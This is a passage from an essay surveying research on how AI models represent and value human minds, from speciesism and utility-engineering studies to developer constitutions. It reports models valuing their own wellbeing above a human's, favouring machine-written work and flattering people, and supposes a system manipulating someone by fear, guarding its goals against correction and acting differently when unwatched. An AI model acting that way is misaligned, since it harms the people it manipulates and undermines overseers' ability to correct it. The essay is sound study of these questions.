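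The partners in both experiments were AIs, so the results show how well a model can follow another mind, but not how it regards human minds. They do give a reason to distrust verbal evidence. A model might describe a person's beliefs correctly and then act as though the person had none, simply because it failed to connect its description to its actions.

### How people and models rank minds

At present, people rate AI systems on a level with insects or below them. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate 26 things, from a rock to an adult human, based on a picture and a two-sentence description of each. On average, participants rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. The robot dog Jennie scored highest of the AI systems on this measure, but still far below an ant. Participants also rated mistreating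 any of the AI systems as more wrong than mistreating the rock but less wrong than mistreating the ant.

People gave AI systems higher ratings for agency, the capacity to plan and control oneself. They rated Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, about as high on agency as a chicken. They also held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. So people don't rate the minds of AI systems on a single scale, and a superintelligence might not rate human minds on one either. It could rate humans low on planning and high on feeling, which is roughly how many people think of animals.

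Researchers mostly learn how models rank humans and animals by asking them who should live or whose interests count. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested whether language models discriminate against animals. The models usually recognised statements that discriminated against animals, but seldom condemned them. When they had to choose between saving one person and saving several animals, they were more likely than human participants to save the person.

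When Jotautaitė and colleagues varied the mental abilities of the humans and animals involved, the models showed no preference for a human over an equally capable animal, and they tended to favour the animal when it was more capable. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. If a superintelligence kept the same rule, it would rank itself above people but still rank people above insects.

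Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, looked for rankings that models might not state openly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and worked out which set of values would best explain the choices. For a number *N* of lives or other goods of one kind, they fitted a value of the form

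U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

with different constants *a* and *b* for each kind. Setting the values of two kinds equal gives an exchange rate between them. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

People would have good reason to be afraid of a powerful system that acted on such values. But the researchers calculated the rate of ten Americans to one Japanese person from GPT-4o's short answers to forced choices. The model never produced that rate itself, and it made no decision that affected anybody. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that results of this kind are fragile, and that allowing a neutral answer can change them drastically. A person who had to pick between two strangers' lives a thousand times might also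 develop a pattern without holding any view that would justify it. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more consistently, which is hard to explain if the answers are just noise.

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues had language models choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films based on short descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more than half the time, and did so more often than human judges. If companies use such models to pick suppliers or job applicants, people who write for themselves could be at a disadvantage.

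The models in that study had no information about who had written what, so they can't have rated work lower because a human wrote it. They may have favoured a familiar style. Peng and colleagues' twins, however, rated ideas as less creative when told that a human had produced them, although elsewhere they expressed more trust in people than the real people did. This is a small example of stated regard for humans not carrying over to judgements of their work. It isn't clear evidence of the model's own opinion, though, because each twin was supposed to answer as a particular person.

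### What developers ask of their models

Some developers have written down how their models should regard people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company hopes to give its models. Claude is meant to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and to respect their right to make choices about their own lives, including choices it disagrees with. It may change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or in other ways that "bypass someone's rational agency". The constitution describes it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

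These rules come close to Strawson's participant attitude. The machine that frightened a woman into selling her farm would break them, even if selling was in her interest. The rules also make sense only if people have a capacity for reasoning that can be bypassed, so a model that followed them sincerely could hardly regard us as acting only on reflex.

The constitution also discourages Claude from seeing humans as a foreign species. It notes that human civilisation shaped Claude, and says Claude need not think of humans and AIs as opposing camps. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, focuses more on how its models should behave than on how they should see people. It tells them to help people reach their own decisions, and not to steer users towards the models' own agenda through psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts.

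Such documents are evidence of what the developers want. Anthropic acknowledges that its training may fail and leave a model with mistaken values, and gives this as a reason for asking Claude not to undermine human oversight.

### Whether the respect would last

A current model's statement that humans are thinking beings is very weak evidence of how it models people. The model learned to write from people, nearly all of whom believe that people think. Its developers then trained it further on human judgements of its answers, and few judges would favour an answer that likened humans to insects.

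Predictions are better evidence, because politeness doesn't make a prediction correct, but it still affects them. Peng and colleagues' twins did particularly badly on questions where one answer would make a person look good, and they seem to have given that answer too often. Models may predict that people are rational, well-informed and trusting partly because they have learned to flatter people.

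A small amount of training can also change how a model represents people. Huang and colleagues trained two open models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour from games, questionnaires and published research. The models became 46 to 63 per cent better at matching the range of behaviour across a population, but only 4 to 12 per cent better at predicting individuals. They had learned how much people differ, which is a step towards representing people accurately, and nothing in the results suggests that they began to represent people as more mechanical. Other training could presumably make a model's representation of people less accurate.

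As AI systems become more capable, their belief that humans reason and their respect for that reasoning would probably change in different ways. The belief helps a system predict people, so a more capable system has reason to keep it or replace it with a more accurate one. Respect doesn't improve prediction in this way, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, it need not grow with capability.

Ali Minai, a computer engineer, doubts that an AI's respect for humans could be made permanent. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that a generally intelligent agent would have to be creative, set its own goals and keep learning throughout what could be a very long life. Any "factory settings" for good behaviour might then fade, or the agent might discard them. Minai thinks we should expect no more of it than of well-behaved people and trained animals, whose conduct is almost always acceptable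 but never guaranteed.

No experiment supports this argument, and a system's goals might last longer than Minai expects. A machine that wanted people to make their own decisions would have the same reason as any other machine to protect its current goals. Many people also keep the manners and morals their parents taught them, even though they go on learning throughout their lives. But parents don't usually raise a child who will be able to out-think everyone who might correct it, so the comparison is a limited guide.

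To find out whether a more capable system still respected people's reasoning, researchers would have to test it in situations where ignoring that reasoning was easier. They could give it a task that would take a minute if it frightened someone or a week if it persuaded them, and let it believe that nobody was checking.
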